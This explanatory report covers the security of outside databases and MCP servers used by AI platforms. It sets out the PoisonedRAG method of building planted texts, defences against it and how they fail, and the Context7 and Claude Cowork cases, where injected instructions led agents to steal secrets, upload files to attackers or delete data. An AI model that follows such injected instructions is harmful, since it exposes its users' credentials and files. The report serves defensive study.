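# Security of outside databases and data nodes connected to AI platforms

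## How an AI platform draws on outside databases

An AI platform is a service built around a large language model. To answer users' requests, it may fetch data or act in other services on their behalf. Much of that data is in databases that other organisations own and run. A data node is an outside database or search service that answers the platform's queries over a network, and the node operator is the organisation that runs it.

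AI platforms draw on outside databases because a model's training data stops at some date and leaves out most private and licensed material. They usually do this through retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software fetches passages relevant to the question and adds them to the model's input before the model answers. *Security and Privacy in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Palanisamy, Chalapathi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, credits RAG with better factual grounding and with updates that need no retraining. It also warns that false or hostile content in the retrieved text can steer the answer, and that the user's question may be sent to places where others can record it.

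### One request from question to answer

A bank analyst advising on a freight company's loan renewal might ask the bank's AI platform whether anything since March should change the bank's view of the borrower. The platform can draw on the bank's own loan files, a market database the bank licenses from a vendor, and a news node that serves articles from many newspapers.

The platform's software gives the model the question and a list of functions it may call. Each function comes with a tool description, which explains what the function does and when to use it. The model outputs a structured request, such as a search of the loan files for the company's name. The software runs the search and adds the result to the model's input, after which the model may request another call. One question often leads to several calls. *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (Agentic AI Foundation,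 2026) gives the example of a user preparing for a meeting, where ChatGPT may need to check a calendar, recent messages, emails and stored documents. Later calls also depend on the results of earlier ones. If the loan files show that the freight company has asked to postpone a payment, the model may search the news node for reports of that request, and the wording of an outside query then comes from a confidential file.

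The market database can work by exact lookup, since a share has a symbol and a price has a date. Loan memos and news articles are prose, and a search for "liquidity trouble" by keyword would miss an article about drivers whose wages came late. Search services get round this with embeddings. An embedding model turns a piece of text into a long list of numbers, and its makers train it so that texts of similar meaning get similar lists. One can picture each list as an arrow in a space of several hundred dimensions. The service computes an arrow for every passage in advance. When a question arrives, it computes an arrow *q* for the question and ranks each passage's arrow *d* by their cosine distance:

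distance(*q*, *d*) = 1 − (*q* · *d*) / (|*q*| |*d*|)

The product *q* · *d* multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results. Dividing by the arrows' lengths means that only their directions affect the distance, which is 0 when the arrows point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles. The service returns the few passages with the smallest distances. OpenMined, a non-profit that builds software for querying other people's data, sets up such a search in about fifty lines of code in its *Tutorial*.

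Cosine distance measures how similar two texts are in meaning, not whether they are true. An invented report that the freight company has lost its largest customer can be as close to the analyst's question as a true one, and a forger who guesses the question can write a text that is even closer.

The platform then adds the passages to the model's input. The *Tutorial*'s code joins them with blank lines, writes "Context:" above and "Question:" below, adds an instruction to answer only from the context, and sends everything as one string. The model processes that string as a single sequence of tokens (words and fragments of words) and computes what should come next. More careful platforms label each passage with its source, and chat models use special markers to separate the developer's, the user's and the fetched text. But these labels and markers are also tokens in the same sequence. Developers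 train models to give the user's words more authority than a web page's, which works much of the time but does not guarantee that the model will do so. Because the model receives instructions and data together, it may follow a sentence in a news article that reads like an order. Ordinary database software can avoid this problem by sending a command and its data through separate channels, so that a customer's name, for example, can never run as a command.

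In *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026) tested the security of live servers and traced several kinds of flaw to how the model uses tool descriptions and fetched content. The model treats both as trusted context and generates the inputs for its next action from them.

### Copies, connectors and federations

The bank's loan files are a copied collection. Before anyone asks a question, the platform's software splits the documents into chunks, computes an embedding for each chunk and stores them all in an index the bank controls. The bank could treat outside material the same way if a licence allowed it. Questions would then stay inside the bank, and staff could inspect the content before the model sees it. But the copy goes out of date, and false documents planted in it keep appearing in answers until someone finds them. OpenMined's *Why Blocking, Licensing & Pay-to-Access Are Insufficient* argues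 that content owners also lose control and attribution once their content is on someone else's server.

A connector leaves the content where it is and queries it at the moment of the request. The common standard for connectors is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic released in November 2024. The platform, called the "host", runs a small client program for each connection. Each client connects to an MCP server, which the vendor of the market database might run. The client requests a list of the server's tools and receives each tool's name, a description in ordinary language and a specification of the inputs. The model picks a tool and fills in the inputs, the client sends the call, and the server queries its database and returns text. A server can also offer ready-made prompts and "resources", which are data items with an address. Some MCP servers run on the user's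 own computer, but this report is concerned with those that run on someone else's.

Until July 2026, a connection opened with a handshake in which both ends stated their version and abilities. A revision of 28 July 2026 removed the handshake. Each request now carries that information itself, so any of an operator's machines can handle it. *MCP Graduates to Enterprise Infrastructure* (McCaffrey, 2026) calls the revision the largest since launch. Operators have been slow to adopt the change. On 24 November, Wang, Zhu and colleagues probed a random sample of listed servers for *Remote MCP Endpoints After the Stateless Revision* (2026). Of the 549 servers whose version they could observe, 400 still showed only the old behaviour.

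The bank gets fresher data but has less control, because the vendor can change the content, the tools or their descriptions at any time, and connectors do change after approval.

The market database admits only subscribers, so the platform must present an access token, a credential that lets one service read or change data in another on a user's behalf. Services usually issue these tokens using a standard called OAuth. The analyst logs in once on the vendor's page and consents, and the vendor issues a token. The platform stores the token and attaches it to every query. Anyone who copies the token can generally do whatever it permits until it expires or the vendor cancels it.

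In a federation, a hub sends one question to several data nodes and combines their replies. The arrangement is called federated RAG when each collection stays with its owner and a model writes the final answer from the nodes' replies. LlamaIndex, a company that makes software for building RAG systems, released an early version in 2024. The company's *Querying a network of knowledge with llama-index-networks* explains it through three invented people. Beth and Bob each have a RAG system over their own documents and wrap it in a "contributor service", a small web service with its own address. Alex runs the hub. The hub sends Alex's question to every contributor, stores the replies as if they were passages from a search, and gives them to a model that writes one answer. Since Beth's and Bob's systems contain their own models, the text that reaches Alex's model may already be another model's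 summary. LlamaIndex said little about privacy. It assumed that the shared data complied with the law and expected the tools for ensuring this to come later.

OpenMined's Syft network, as it stands in late 2026, is more elaborate. OpenMined's *Make Your Knowledge Queryable Without Giving It Up* describes two products: Syft Space, a program with which an operator indexes documents and opens them to queries, and SyftHub, a directory in which users find such nodes. A query goes through four stages, which OpenMined's *Federating AI with Attribution-Based Control* sets out:

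1. Each owner computes embeddings for its own documents on its own machines.
2. The user picks sources by name, and the query goes only to those.
3. At each node the owner's policies decide who may ask and what may leave. An owner can limit the number of queries, charge for them, have a person review replies, or run a model that filters out private details.
4. The hub joins the replies, keeps a record of which source supplied what, and a model writes an answer with citations.

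An owner's collection stays with the owner, but the passages that answer a query do not, although OpenMined advertises that data never leaves the owner. In the *Tutorial*, the hub copies the full text of the best-matching documents into the prompt, and in the live demonstration the prompt goes to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model that the network offers as a service. An owner who objects can release only summaries, or require that the combining model run in a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor that the machine's administrator cannot look into. The *Tutorial*'s hub also doesn't check the distances it uses to rank passages. Each node computes how close its own passages are to the question, and the hub keeps the closest, so a Byzantine node, one that may report anything, could report a distance of zero to get its passages selected.

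The *Tutorial* uses public sources (Hacker News, arXiv and GitHub listings) that OpenMined calls illustrative. OpenMined's *The missing layer for collective intelligence* lists sub-networks for publishers, genomics, creators and auditors of AI systems. News organisations can join OpenMined's beta programme, *Talk to the World*. Interest extends beyond this non-profit. *AI spaces from silos to sovereign cross organizational intelligence*, from the German research institute Fraunhofer ISST, lists federated RAG among techniques that have proved feasible in fields from pharmaceutical logistics to smart buildings.

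A platform can combine the three arrangements. Syft, for example, has its own MCP connector. The analyst's single request might use a copied collection for the loan files, an MCP server for the market data, and a hub that reaches the news node and several others.

### How many MCP servers there are

Published counts differ severalfold because they measure different things. The most recent comes from Wang and colleagues, who found 49,562 records in the official MCP registry on 24 October 2026, of which 31,326 gave a usable public address for a remote server. They sent harmless requests to 1,000 of these addresses. In October, 40 were unreachable. A month later, 119 were, including 47 on a single failing host. Applied to all 31,326 entries, these rates give about 30,000 reachable entries in October and 27,600 in November. These totals are for entries rather than separate machines, since the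 1,000 sampled entries had only 791 different hostnames.

Scans of the internet also find servers that nobody has listed. *MCP Servers on the Internet*, by the internet-scanning company Censys, counted 12,520 MCP services on 28 April 2026 and more than 21,000 by 6 May. Censys had started looking only on 24 April, so much of that rise may come from its scanner finding services that already existed. Judging by the names of their tools, 1,056 of the 12,520 offered direct database queries, 411 dealt in market data or trading and 388 in news, which are the kinds of source the analyst needs. *MCP-Eco* (Tounoussi, Sayagh and colleagues, 2026) gives the largest figure, 78,302, but it counts candidate software projects found by June 2026, many of which may never have run as a public service.

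Padilla confirmed 464 live servers in one round of measurement in July 2026, but 41.6% of them were gone three days later. The registry sample was far more stable, probably because operators who register a server intend to keep it running, whereas Padilla also drew on scan databases and certificate logs, which pick up short-lived experiments. Use has grown faster than any of these counts. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, ChatGPT users triggered 98 times as many MCP calls in August 2026 as in January.

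### Who has to trust whom

The user, the platform, the node operator and the author of the content all have a stake in the analyst's answer. The analyst, as the user, sees the least of the process. The analyst sees a paragraph with links and relies on the platform to have chosen sensible sources, sent out no more than each query needed and kept the access tokens safe.

The platform relies on the operator of the news node to pass on articles as the newspapers published them. The operator may not have written any of the articles itself. Digiday describes one such business, Bria, which aggregates content from many publishers under licence for use in corporate AI systems. An honest operator of this kind can still serve a false article, because it depends on the authors for its content, just as the bank does. The authors also depend on the operator to pay them. Bria uses its own attribution model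 to estimate how much of a publisher's content went into an answer and splits the revenue equally with the publisher, who has to take the estimate largely on trust.

Operators must also trust the platforms. OpenMined's *for Publishers* suggests that a publisher might give readers' bots free access and charge trading bots 0.05 cents a query, which works only if trading bots identify themselves as trading bots. Once an article has reached the platform, the operator has little besides a contract to stop the platform from keeping it.

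More than four parties are often involved. In *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined 119 servers that use OAuth and found that 81 pass requests on to another service. The firm that the bank approved may therefore be a customer of another firm that the bank doesn't know about.

### Where the request can go wrong

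Poisoning means planting or altering content in a data source so that systems drawing on it give wrong or harmful output. An example is a forged article about the freight company's insolvency. Indirect prompt injection puts instructions, rather than false facts, into the fetched content, and the model follows them as if its user had given them. Sohail (2026) explains in *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* that the attacker needs no access to the user's own prompt, and that with MCP the instructions can sit in a tool's name or description and reach the model before it fetches anything. Exfiltration means moving private data to a party not entitled to it. It is often the purpose of an injection. For example, a line hidden in an article could direct the model to put the bank's internal credit rating into its next search query.

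| Stage of the analyst's request | What can go wrong there |
|---|---|
| The platform loads the tool descriptions | Indirect prompt injection through a description |
| The model searches the loan files | Poisoning, if a borrower's false document has got into the files |
| The platform queries the market database | Theft of the access token; the vendor learns which company interests the bank |
| The platform queries the news node | The operator learns the question; exfiltration, if the query carries details from the loan files |
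| The news node returns articles | Poisoning; indirect prompt injection; loss of the operator's content to a user who copies it |
| The model writes the answer | Exfiltration, if the answer contains a web link with private data in its address |

Data leaks in both directions between an AI platform and an outside database, sometimes without an attacker. Each query reveals something about its sender to the database's operator. A vendor that sees a bank look up one small freight company ten times in a morning can guess that the bank will soon make a decision. Palanisamy and colleagues include query logs among the places where sensitive information leaks. Federation increases this exposure because a hub that queries five nodes gives five operators a copy of the question.

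Each reply also discloses part of the operator's collection. By asking hundreds of narrow questions, a user can reconstruct much of a news node's archive or test whether it contains a particular document. Fees and query limits slow this down. Some operators don't check who is connecting. Zhou and colleagues identified 7,973 live remote MCP servers, of which 40.55% exposed their tools without authentication. Most of the open servers they examined were tests or demonstrations, but one was a company's customer database meant for internal use. Anyone who connected could query more than 5,000 records with names, phone numbers and home or business addresses.

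## False documents planted in a searched collection: the PoisonedRAG experiments

The bank's platform could fetch a forged article about the freight company's insolvency even if it were one text among millions on the news node. In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2025) measured how often such forgeries succeed. They planted five short texts per question in collections of 2.7 to 8.8 million, and the models usually gave the wrong answer the researchers had chosen. Zou posted the first version of the paper in February 2024. Other researchers have since built attacks and defences on its method, and some have reused its planted texts unchanged.

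### What a planted text has to do

The attacker picks a question and a wrong answer to it. In the paper's main example, the question is who runs OpenAI and the wrong answer is Tim Cook. Zou and colleagues also mention false reports that a company faces bankruptcy, which is the same problem the bank faces. The attacker can't read the collection or query the platform's model, and can only add texts, for example by editing a wiki, publishing a fake news story or, as an insider, uploading a file. For Wikipedia, the paper cites an earlier estimate that an attacker could get malicious edits into 6.5% of documents.

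A planted text must meet two conditions. The search must return it among the top results for the chosen question (the retrieval condition), and a model that receives it as context must output the chosen answer (the generation condition). These conditions can conflict. A text that only repeats the question would rank first in the search but contain no answer, while a false statement in natural prose may rank too low to reach the model.

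Zou and colleagues therefore build each false document from two parts, one for each condition. For the generation condition, they have a language model write a false statement of about 30 words. They then give a model the statement as its only context and request a new version if it doesn't produce the chosen answer. This took fewer than three attempts on average. For the retrieval condition, they put the question itself in front of the statement, because no other text is more similar to the question. They use this method in the black-box setting, where the attacker knows nothing about the search software. In the white-box setting, the attacker has a copy of the embedding model, which is realistic when a platform uses a public one, and can swap words in the first part to raise the similarity score further.

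The experiments tested each part of the planted text alone. On a collection called Natural Questions, the search always returned the question part, but the attack succeeded only 3% of the time. The false statement filled about half of the top five search results and succeeded 69% of the time. The two together succeeded 97% of the time. On another collection, HotpotQA, the false statement alone succeeded every time. An ordinary false article that doesn't contain the question can therefore be enough.

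### Why five texts can outrank millions

Suppose the analyst asks whether the freight company is insolvent. The invented scores below show each passage's similarity to that question, calculated as 1 minus the cosine distance.

| Rank | Passage | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Planted text A | 0.91 |
| 2 | Planted text B | 0.89 |
| 3 | Planted text C | 0.88 |
| 4 | Planted text D | 0.86 |
| 5 | Planted text E | 0.84 |
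| 6 | Trade-press article on the company's debts | 0.78 |
| 7 | Report of the company's annual results | 0.74 |
| 8 | Article on a rival's insolvency | 0.69 |
| 9 and below | Millions of other articles | under 0.69 |

The search scores each passage against the question separately and keeps the best five. The millions of low-scoring articles don't affect the result, and adding ten million more about football wouldn't either. The planted texts only have to score higher than the few genuine articles closest to the question. If a newspaper had printed an article that scored 0.87, that article would take fourth place and push text E out of the top five.

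The real searches came close to this. On Natural Questions, an average of 4.8 of the top five results were planted texts.

### How often the attack succeeded

The researchers used three public collections. Natural Questions and HotpotQA contain passages from Wikipedia, and MS-MARCO contains web pages found by Microsoft's Bing. For each collection, they chose 100 questions with short factual answers and had GPT-4 invent a wrong answer to each question. The attack success rate is the share of these questions for which the model gave the invented answer. The results below are for the black-box attack on PaLM 2, then a leading Google model.

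| Collection | Texts in it | Right answers without an attack | Planted share of top five | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 2,681,468 | 70% | 96% | 97% |
| HotpotQA | 5,233,329 | 80% | 100% | 99% |
| MS-MARCO | 8,841,823 | 83% | 89% | 91% |

Five planted texts make up about one in 540,000 of the texts in the Natural Questions collection. The black-box attack succeeded 88% to 99% of the time across eight models, including GPT-4. White-box attackers, who have access to the embedding model, did about as well, so keeping that model secret would protect a platform very little. In a larger collection of 21 million Wikipedia passages, the black-box attack still succeeded at least 94% of the time.

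These rates are slightly too high, because the scoring software counted any reply that contained the wrong answer. When the researchers read GPT-4's replies on Natural Questions themselves, the rate fell from 97% to 92%. Some planted texts set their false claim in an "alternate universe", and GPT-4 repeated that phrase but also gave the true answer.

The attack can succeed without filling all five places in the search results. In the longer version of the paper, Zou and colleagues fixed the number of planted texts among the five results. On Natural Questions, the attack succeeded 48% of the time with one planted text and every time with five. It is also hard to notice. When the researchers asked the poisoned collection 1,000 unrelated questions, the black-box texts appeared in the results for 0.3% of them and changed no answers. An operator who checks a news node with random questions would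 probably find nothing wrong.

### Later attacks, and some weaker results

Planting one text takes less effort than planting five and is harder to detect. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) presents CorruptRAG, an attack limited to one planted text per question. Mohanty, Patel and colleagues (2026) report in *TriShieldRAG* that CorruptRAG succeeded 86% to 98% of the time on the same three collections. That is roughly double the success rate of a single text in Zou's attack, so the wording of planted texts matters as well as their number. In *One Shot Dominance*, Chang, Li and colleagues also present a single-document attack, and they criticize earlier methods for either needing several documents or working only on simple questions.

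The attacker doesn't have to guess the user's exact words. When Zou and colleagues reworded questions from the Natural Questions dataset after planting their texts, the attack still succeeded 87% of the time. Attacking questions that the attacker can't foresee is harder. An older method plants strings of random characters that searches return for almost any question. In Zou's tests, these strings took nearly all of the top search results but produced the chosen answer at most 3% of the time, because they meet only the retrieval condition. *Topic-FlipRAG* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) has a scope between these two attacks, targeting the opinions a model expresses across a whole topic. Mohanty and colleagues also cite GASLITE, an attack whose passages ranked highly in nine search models while making up less than a millionth of the collection.

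Other tests found weaker effects. Mohanty and colleagues put Zou's planted texts for Natural Questions, unchanged, in the same 2.7 million passages and got a success rate of 79%, compared with 97% in the original test. They attribute the gap to their use of a different embedding model and newer language models. On HotpotQA they got 89%. Zou and colleagues recorded 52% to 72% against an agent that reasons in steps and writes its own search queries.

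The attack's success probably also depends on how well the model can answer without retrieved text. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, put one poisoned passage among ten that came from Google Search. With the small open model Mistral-7B, the attack succeeded on 37% of questions from Natural Questions and 80% of those from RealtimeQA, a set about recent news. Without search results, Mistral could answer 30% of the Natural Questions set and 8% of the RealtimeQA set. If this pattern holds for larger models, the attack works best on the questions for which a platform most needs outside data, such as what has happened to a freight company since March.

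Most of these figures come from models that are several generations old by late 2026. Newer models may be less likely to accept false claims in the documents they retrieve. In the tests by Mohanty and colleagues, Claude sometimes gave the right answer, or pointed out that the passages contradicted each other, in cases where two smaller models repeated the false claim. But 79% and 89% are still high success rates for an attack that had been public for two years.

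### Filtering out suspicious passages

Zou and colleagues tried four simple defences, and none was adequate:

- They reworded the user's question before searching, so that texts built around the original wording might rank lower. This is the test that left 87% success on Natural Questions.
- They deleted exact duplicates. This changed nothing, because a language model had written each planted text separately.
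- They looked for texts with high perplexity, meaning wording that a language model rates as improbable. The planted texts were as fluent as the genuine ones.
- They fetched fifty passages instead of five, so that planted texts could fill at most a tenth of the results. On HotpotQA the attack still succeeded 41% of the time.

*TRIS* (Bin Munir, Ononto and colleagues, 2026) combines three more elaborate filters, which run on fifty fetched passages between the search and the model. The clustering filter computes new embeddings with a different model, sorts the passages into three groups and keeps the largest group. The overlap filter drops any passage whose opening closely matches the question. The memory check has a language model answer the question without any passages and compare each passage with that answer. It drops passages that strongly contradict the answer and keeps any that it can't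 judge. Because the memory check is slow, the recommended setting runs it only when the first two filters disagree.

| | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success without TRIS | 67% | 87% | 64% |
| Attack success with TRIS | 3% | 14% | 4% |
| Right answers, no attack | 76% | 74% | 82% |
| Right answers under attack, without TRIS | 33% | 13% | 32% |
| Right answers under attack, with TRIS | 74% | 58% | 76% |

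TRIS recovers most of the accuracy lost to the attack, but accuracy remains 16 points below the level without an attack on HotpotQA, and 2 and 6 points below it on the other two datasets. The loss is greatest on HotpotQA because its questions require facts from several passages, and the filters sometimes remove a passage that is needed. TRIS also depends on the platform fetching enough passages. With only five, the clustering was unreliable and the attack succeeded at least 85% of the time.

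Most of the protection comes from the overlap filter, which on its own cut the attack's success rate on Natural Questions from 67% to 4%. It works because the original attack puts the question at the front of each planted text. Bin Munir and colleagues then reworded that part, as an attacker who knew about TRIS would. Almost all the planted texts still reached the top fifty, and the overlap filter caught practically none of them. With the clustering and overlap filters on, the attack succeeded 32% of the time instead of 3%. Running the memory check on every question brought this down to 15% and raised the share of right answers from 43% to 61%. But it added 16 to 19 seconds per question, while the other two filters together take about a hundredth of a second.

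The memory check would not help the analyst much. It can only catch claims that contradict something the model learned in training, and the bank queries the news node for later events. Bin Munir and colleagues tested this with ten questions about events after their model's training data ended. The check returned no verdict on any of the passages and kept them all. The other filters removed every planted text in that test, but the platform would have little except the clustering filter to stop a reworded forgery about recent events.

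### Layered filters that fail together

Mohanty and colleagues' system, TriShieldRAG, also has three layers, but each acts at a different stage. The first screens documents when they enter the collection. The second reorders the search results by a trust score. The third gives the remaining passages to Claude, Mistral Small and Llama 3.2 and accepts an answer if at least two of the three agree. An attacker would seem to need a text that gets past all three layers.

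Against Zou's original texts, the system cut the attack's success rate on Natural Questions from 79% to 1%. Nearly all of the reduction came from one rule in the first layer, which added 0.5 to a document's suspicion score if the document contained the question word for word. The threshold for blocking was also 0.5, so this rule alone was enough to block each planted text.

Mohanty and colleagues then left out the question and gave each document an ordinary title, without changing the false statements. All 500 documents passed the first layer. On Natural Questions, the attack succeeded 62% of the time against the full system and 56% of the time with no defence. On HotpotQA, the figures were 85% and 86%. TriShieldRAG still helped indirectly, because leaving out the question to evade it weakened the attack. On Natural Questions, the success rate fell from 79% for the original texts on an unprotected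 platform to 62% for the altered texts against TriShieldRAG. On HotpotQA, the drop was only about 4 points.

The second and third layers failed together because both depend on the retrieved passages as a group. Part of the trust score measures how many words a passage shares with the other results. Five texts that make the same false claim share many words, so they raise each other's scores. The researchers had expected this measure to favour planted texts only once they made up half of the results. It favoured them at 21% on Natural Questions, 25% on HotpotQA and 56% on MS-MARCO. When the three models disagreed, the system discarded the least trusted passages and tried again, but by then the least trusted passage could be the genuine one.

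The trust score even had an advantage it would lack on a real platform, because the researchers had labelled the planted documents as poisoned and the score penalised that label. A real attacker's article would arrive under an ordinary source name, unless the platform could verify sources, for example with the digital signatures covered in a later section.

The next table shows how the attack's success on Natural Questions depended on the number of planted texts among the five results. Zou's figures are for PaLM 2 with no defence. Mohanty's are for planted texts that left out the question, with the second and third layers running.

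| Planted texts among five | Zou and colleagues | Mohanty and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 13% |
| 2 | 76% | 42% |
| 3 | 84% | 60% |
| 4 | 90% | 81% |
| 5 | 100% | 99% |

The lower figures on the right could be due to the newer models, the altered texts or the two layers, and the experiment can't separate these causes. The three models agreed most when there were five planted texts, although they were almost always wrong. The models came from different companies, but they had all received the same false passages.

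Even with no planted texts, the system discarded a genuine passage on 11 of 100 questions, usually because the three models had phrased the same fact differently. It also needs up to six model calls per question instead of one.

### Answering from each passage separately

Xiang and colleagues propose a defence called RobustRAG. The model answers the question once for each passage, with only that passage in its input, and software combines the answers. RobustRAG doesn't try to recognise planted passages, but each one can corrupt only the answer based on it.

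If the question has a fixed set of possible answers, the software can count votes. Free-text answers are harder to count because "Everest" and "the highest mountain is Mount Everest" mean the same thing. RobustRAG therefore extracts the keywords from each answer and counts how many answers contain each one. It keeps the keywords that reach a threshold, and the model writes the final answer from those alone. In the short-answer tests, the threshold was a fifth of the number of passages that produced an answer, up to a maximum of three, so with ten answers a keyword had to appear in at least two. One planted passage can add only one to a keyword's count, however often it repeats the word, so "insolvent" would be dropped unless the answer from a genuine passage also contained it. A second version of RobustRAG combines the answers one token at a time by adding up the probabilities that the model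 assigns to each possible next token.

This design lets the researchers calculate a guarantee, which they call certifiable robustness. Voting is the simplest case. Suppose the search returns *k* passages and the attacker controls *k′* of them, leaving *k* − *k′* genuine ones. Among the genuine passages, let *a* be the number of votes for the leading answer and *b* the number for the runner-up. The worst the attacker can do is give all *k′* votes to the runner-up. The leading answer is therefore certain to win if

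*a* − *b* > *k′*

If one of ten passages is planted, nine are genuine. Suppose six of these indicate that the freight company is solvent and two that it is insolvent. The lead of 4 exceeds the number of planted passages, so nothing the attacker writes can change the result. With four planted passages, only six are genuine, and a split of five to one is not enough because the lead of 4 does not exceed 4. With five planted passages, even a unanimous vote of the other five fails the test, so the guarantee is void once half of the results are poisoned.

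For free text, the software works out which keywords an attacker could add to the final list. It then generates an answer for every possible list and certifies the question if even the worst answer is right. When Mistral-7B answered RealtimeQA questions from ten passages, the software certified 38% of the questions against one planted passage. For these questions, no content in the planted passage, including false claims and hidden instructions, can make the final answer wrong, even if the attacker knows how the defence works. The other 62% have no guarantee, but an attack on them may still fail. In trials, actual attacks succeeded at most 15% of the time.

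Xiang and colleagues computed the certificate on test questions whose right answers they knew, using passages they knew to be genuine. So it predicts how often the system will withstand an attack on similar questions, but not whether today's answer about the freight company is safe.

RobustRAG's effect on accuracy varies by method and task. Without an attack, Mistral answered 71% of RealtimeQA questions correctly with keyword counting, 69% with ordinary RAG, and 62% with the version of the defence that combines tokens. On short biographies, which draw on many details, keyword counting lowered the quality score from 78 to 65 out of 100. The defence made answers 1.2 to 3.7 times slower. It is probably weaker on questions that combine facts from several passages, since no single passage contains the whole answer, but Xiang and colleagues left these for later work. Bin Munir and colleagues tested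 a simplified version of RobustRAG on HotpotQA but got conflicting results. One run under attack got 5% of answers right, and a smaller run with better settings got 67%. They could not fully explain the difference.

*PRA-RAG* (2026) describes a later method of the same type, which draws several groups of three passages from the eight retrieved and combines the groups' embeddings instead of counting words. Its default experiment, like Xiang's main one, has one poisoned passage among the results.

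PoisonedRAG's planted texts took on average 4.8 of the top five places on Natural Questions, and RobustRAG guarantees nothing when planted texts fill that many. Xiang and colleagues consider it realistic to assume few planted passages in web search, since an attacker is unlikely to control most of the top-ranked sites. That assumption is less plausible for a collection to which anyone can add documents. A platform that searches such a collection would have to limit how many of the results an attacker can supply before it could rely on RobustRAG. Mohanty and colleagues suggest a quota on the number of passages from any one source, which requires the platform to know reliably where each passage came from. A hub could also count votes by data node instead of by passage, though a dishonest node would then be the threat.

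The guarantee also depends on how many genuine passages contain the answer, because a passage that doesn't address the question isn't counted in the vote. Dozens of newspapers would report the insolvency of a large airline, and an attacker would have to outnumber their articles with forged ones. If only two genuine articles discuss the freight company's finances, two forged ones are enough to void the guarantee.

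## Hidden instructions from a trusted documentation service: the Context7 flaw of 2026

The planted texts in Zou and colleagues' experiments could make a model give a wrong answer. The Context7 flaw let an attacker plant instructions rather than false claims, and the software that received them could carry them out on a programmer's computer.

Context7 is a data node for programmers, run by the company Upstash. It serves documentation for software libraries, which are packages of ready-made code that other programs use. Libraries change often, so an AI coding assistant that relies on its training may call functions that no longer exist. Assistants such as Cursor, Claude Code and Windsurf therefore query Context7 through its MCP server and add the documentation to the model's input. Infosecurity Magazine's *ContextCrush Flaw Exposes AI Development Tools to Attacks* reports that Context7 has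 more than 8 million downloads and about 50,000 stars on GitHub, a code-sharing site where users star projects they like.

### Custom Rules from strangers

Anyone with a GitHub account could register a library on Context7 and add "Custom Rules", which are instructions to AI assistants about using the library's documentation. An honest maintainer might use them to tell assistants to avoid an outdated function. Context7 delivered the rules unchanged, together with the documentation.

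Researchers at Noma Labs, part of Noma Security, named the flaw ContextCrush and demonstrated an attack. They put malicious instructions in a library's Custom Rules and had a coding assistant request the library's documentation. The assistant searched the computer for .env files, where programmers keep passwords and access keys. It sent the contents to a repository the attacker controlled and then deleted local files, a step the rules described as cleanup. An attacker needed no direct contact with the victim and only had to wait for someone to ask about the library.

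Noma reported the flaw to Upstash on 18 February 2026. Upstash began work the next day, and on 23 February it released a fix that sanitises the rules and adds other safeguards. Noma made the flaw public on 5 March. Infosecurity Magazine found no evidence that anyone had exploited it, but any theft would have happened on programmers' own machines, where Upstash probably couldn't have seen it.

The flaw entered the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities much later, on 18 August, as NIST's *CVE-2026-75130 Detail* (2026) records. The security company VulnCheck rated it 6.4 out of 10, or medium, while Infosecurity Magazine had called it critical. VulnCheck's *Context7 2.1.2 Prompt Injection via Custom AI Instructions* rates the potential harm as none for Context7 itself but high for the confidentiality, integrity and availability of connected systems. The scoring method gives such indirect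 harm less weight, which probably explains the medium rating.

### Why a read-only service could delete files

Context7 only returns text and can't open or delete anything on a programmer's computer. The coding assistant that receives the text can do both, because its work requires it to read files, run commands and use the network with the programmer's permissions. It therefore already had the access it needed to carry out the planted rules. A company that approves a connector because it is "read-only" has checked what the outside service can do directly, but not what the service's text could lead the model to do with its other tools.

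Context7's popularity didn't protect users either. Stars and downloads measure how many people use the service, not what a stranger has written in one library's rules. Scores for individual libraries are more relevant, but Noma's researchers warned that attackers can manipulate GitHub reputations, popularity rankings and trust scores. Even without manipulation, a score reflects a library's past, so an owner could earn a good one with harmless rules and then replace them with harmful ones.

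### The lethal trifecta

Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection" in 2022, argues in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) that such instructions can lead to theft when an agent combines three capabilities. The table applies this test to the Context7 demonstration and to the bank analyst's request.

| Capability | Context7 demonstration | Bank analyst's request |
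|---|---|---|
| Access to private data | Passwords and keys in .env files | The bank's loan files |
| Exposure to untrusted content | Custom Rules written by a stranger | Articles from the news node |
| A way to send data out | Upload to a repository | Search queries to outside sources |

Each capability is useful and may be safe alone. The danger comes from combining them, which Willison argues MCP encourages by making tools from different suppliers easy to mix. A single connector can also have all three. In May 2025, researchers showed that GitHub's own MCP server could read public issue reports, which anyone can file, read private code, and publish that code in a proposed change. When researchers report such an attack on one company's product, the company usually closes the route by which the data left, but no supplier can do this when a user has combined tools from several suppliers.

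Removing any one of the three prevents the theft. OpenAI took this approach with Lockdown Mode, an optional ChatGPT setting released in June 2026 that limits outgoing network requests. In a note collected in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, Willison welcomed it because the limits are enforced by fixed rules, not by another model that an attacker could manipulate. Fixed rules can still fail if they allow a site where an attacker can receive data. In January 2026, Anthropic's agent Claude Cowork could contact only a short list of approved sites, but the list included Anthropic's own, and the security firm PromptArmor got the agent to upload a user's files there to an attacker's account.

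The trifecta covers theft but not every other harm. Blocking outgoing requests would have kept the passwords on the programmer's computer, but the assistant could still have deleted the files. OpenAI warns that hidden instructions can still affect ChatGPT's answers in Lockdown Mode.

### When one app changes how the model uses another

In the Context7 case, text from a connector misdirected the assistant's own tools. *Confused ChatGPT* (Wang, Jha and Lin, 2026) showed that one connector can also misdirect how the model uses another. The paper studied ChatGPT apps, outside services that users connect to ChatGPT. The catalogue grew from 122 apps in December 2025 to 888 by early May 2026. All the apps in a conversation share one context, so the model's input mixes the user's messages with material from every app.

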